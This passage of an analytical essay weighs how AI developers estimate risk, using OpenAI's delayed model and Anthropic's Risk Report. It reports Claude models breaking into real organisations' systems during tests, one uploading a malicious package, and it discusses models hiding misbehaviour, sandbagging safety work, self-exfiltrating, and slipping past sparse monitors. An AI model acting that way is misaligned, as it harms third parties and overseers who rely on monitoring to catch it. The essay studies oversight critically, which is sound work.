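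Reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings, and in November it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore waited at most about two months longer than planned for an upgrade. A delay that short is worth accepting to avoid even a small chance of serious harm, if the work between the two versions removed the problem. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove its cause, so good scores for GPT-6.2 on those tests would be weak evidence that the problem was gone. Good scores on tests that OpenAI had not used while fixing the model would be better evidence.

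### How Anthropic's Risk Report estimates harm

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than OpenAI has. Its second Risk Report, which appeared on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models up to 15 July. It considers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, it is close to a textbook calculation of expected loss, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The harm from each kind of misalignment is

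probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

and the total risk is the sum over all kinds. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It fills in the formula mostly with words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
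|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without being noticed. If they can't hide misbehaviour well, the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it.

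The expected harm depends heavily on whether the models can hide misalignment well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if they can't, unknown misalignment in most situations has a probability of 0.1 per cent and would do 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards would miss half of that harm. The expected harm is then 0.5 units. If the models can hide it well, the probability might be 5 per cent and the share missed 90 per cent, for an expected harm of 45 units. Someone who gives this second case only a 5 per cent chance should put the overall expected harm at about 2.7 units, with more than four fifths of it coming from the second case.

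This helps explain the most discussed change in the Risk Report. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web quotes it admitting that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it made the change because it had become less certain of them. Senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating.

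Anthropic gave the bad case more weight than its best estimate supported. This could be called ambiguity aversion, but a Bayesian should also allow for the possibility that an argument is wrong, which can raise expected harm fivefold, as in the example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the old rating was never tenable, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total that includes it can't be "very low". He was inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but noted that the labels have no strict definitions.

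Anthropic does give numbers for new kinds of biological weapon. It estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced group attempts one, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. The overall estimates it cites, one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, are ten times as high, which would fit ten such groups.

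The top of that range is about 0.2 per cent a year. Anthropic expects such an attack to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. It calculates that even a 1 per cent yearly chance of another Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and the expected damage at the top of the range would be about twice that. A risk can therefore be worth spending a great deal to reduce even when Anthropic calls the whole sequence "highly unlikely". However, the estimate is for the catastrophe itself and doesn't show how much of the risk comes from Anthropic's models.

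Anthropic concludes that the benefits of its continued work on AI outweigh the downsides. The benefits it lists are its safeguards, its research, its support for regulation and the example it sets for other companies. Mowshowitz sees some merit in this but points out that the company can't be objective about its own existence. Readers also can't check the comparison, because Anthropic doesn't quantify the benefits.

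### The limitations Anthropic lists

Anthropic is unusually open about what could be wrong with its estimates. Among the weaknesses it reports are these:

- It may be wrong about how well its models can hide misbehaviour, in which case many of its other claims would fail too.
- A model that quietly does poor work on safety research is inherently hard to catch.
- Dangerous abilities and tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow.
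- Its monitoring misses some of the work that AI agents do inside the company, and there are simple ways to disable it.
- Its clearest tests of whether AI can automate research no longer register improvements, because the models do too well on them.
- By mistake, it exposed models' written reasoning to the scoring process in part of their training, including 2.7 per cent of training episodes for Mythos 5. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

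The Risk Report also corrects the previous report. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. The gap began the same month as the precautionary release of Opus 4, so the safeguards that made that release acceptable were never as complete as Anthropic believed.

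Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still changed its rating of the biological risk in February from "very low" to "low", and conceded that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems had gone unnoticed. The correction is a better guide to the reliability of its estimates than the ratings themselves. An analyst can multiply probabilities correctly and still be far too confident if nobody has checked that a safeguard is switched on.

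### Real break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

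Anthropic found the first three incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which it began doing after OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but the rate depends heavily on the conditions. In late July the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5, after removing the usual safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 of those runs, or about one in 12, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute's conditions were much more permissive, so neither rate predicts what happens in ordinary use.

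The incidents are stronger evidence about monitoring. Anthropic's argument that it would probably stop a misbehaving model has four steps: the model would try more than once, many attempts would occur where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would respond in time. Even if each step were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 66 per cent of the time.

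Monitors examined only 0.2 per cent of exchanges in the part of the company's traffic where the incidents happened. If each of the three incidents had been a single exchange, the chance of sampling at least one would have been 0.6 per cent. An incident that lasted 100 exchanges would have had about an 18 per cent chance of being sampled, though the sampled exchange might have looked harmless.

Suppose someone was 90 per cent confident that Anthropic's monitoring would catch four in five such break-ins, and thought it would catch one in 20 if they were wrong. After three misses, their confidence should fall to about 8 per cent. This treats the misses as independent, but the same gap in coverage caused all three. If we count them as one miss, confidence falls only to about 65 per cent, but the earlier estimate was too optimistic either way.

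The four break-ins show that monitors would catch a smaller share of misbehaviour than Anthropic had assumed, and that share is an important input to the risk estimate. This doesn't mean the risk of catastrophe is high, because the break-ins were far less severe than the harms the Risk Report rates, and a model that pursues its task recklessly is different from one that plots against its developer.

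### Missing outcomes and mixed motives

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out what it would have done. It might have broken into a hospital's network or saved a million people an hour a week. Even when a model is released, the outcome is weaker evidence about the decision than one might expect. If a release had a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, 19 in 20 such releases would go well, and each time the developer would seem to have made the right decision.

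Motives are just as hard to observe. Cynics could say that OpenAI cancelled a launch to make its technology seem powerful. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has a model it does not plan to release. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. If the main reason was specialisation, we can't learn anything from the decision about how Anthropic treats risk. Even a sincere developer may have several reasons for a choice, and a criterion that fits the choice may not be the one its staff used.

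Most of the facts come from the companies, though the UK institute's tests are an important exception. Outsiders also sometimes see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about the break-ins, including whether Anthropic could confirm that the first three were the only ones.

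Companies also decide which cases outsiders hear about. Jackson notes that when OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Developers have good reason to announce a delayed or cancelled launch, because it makes them look responsible. They have much less reason to announce that managers released a model that had narrowly failed an internal standard. The known cases may therefore make developers look more cautious than they are.
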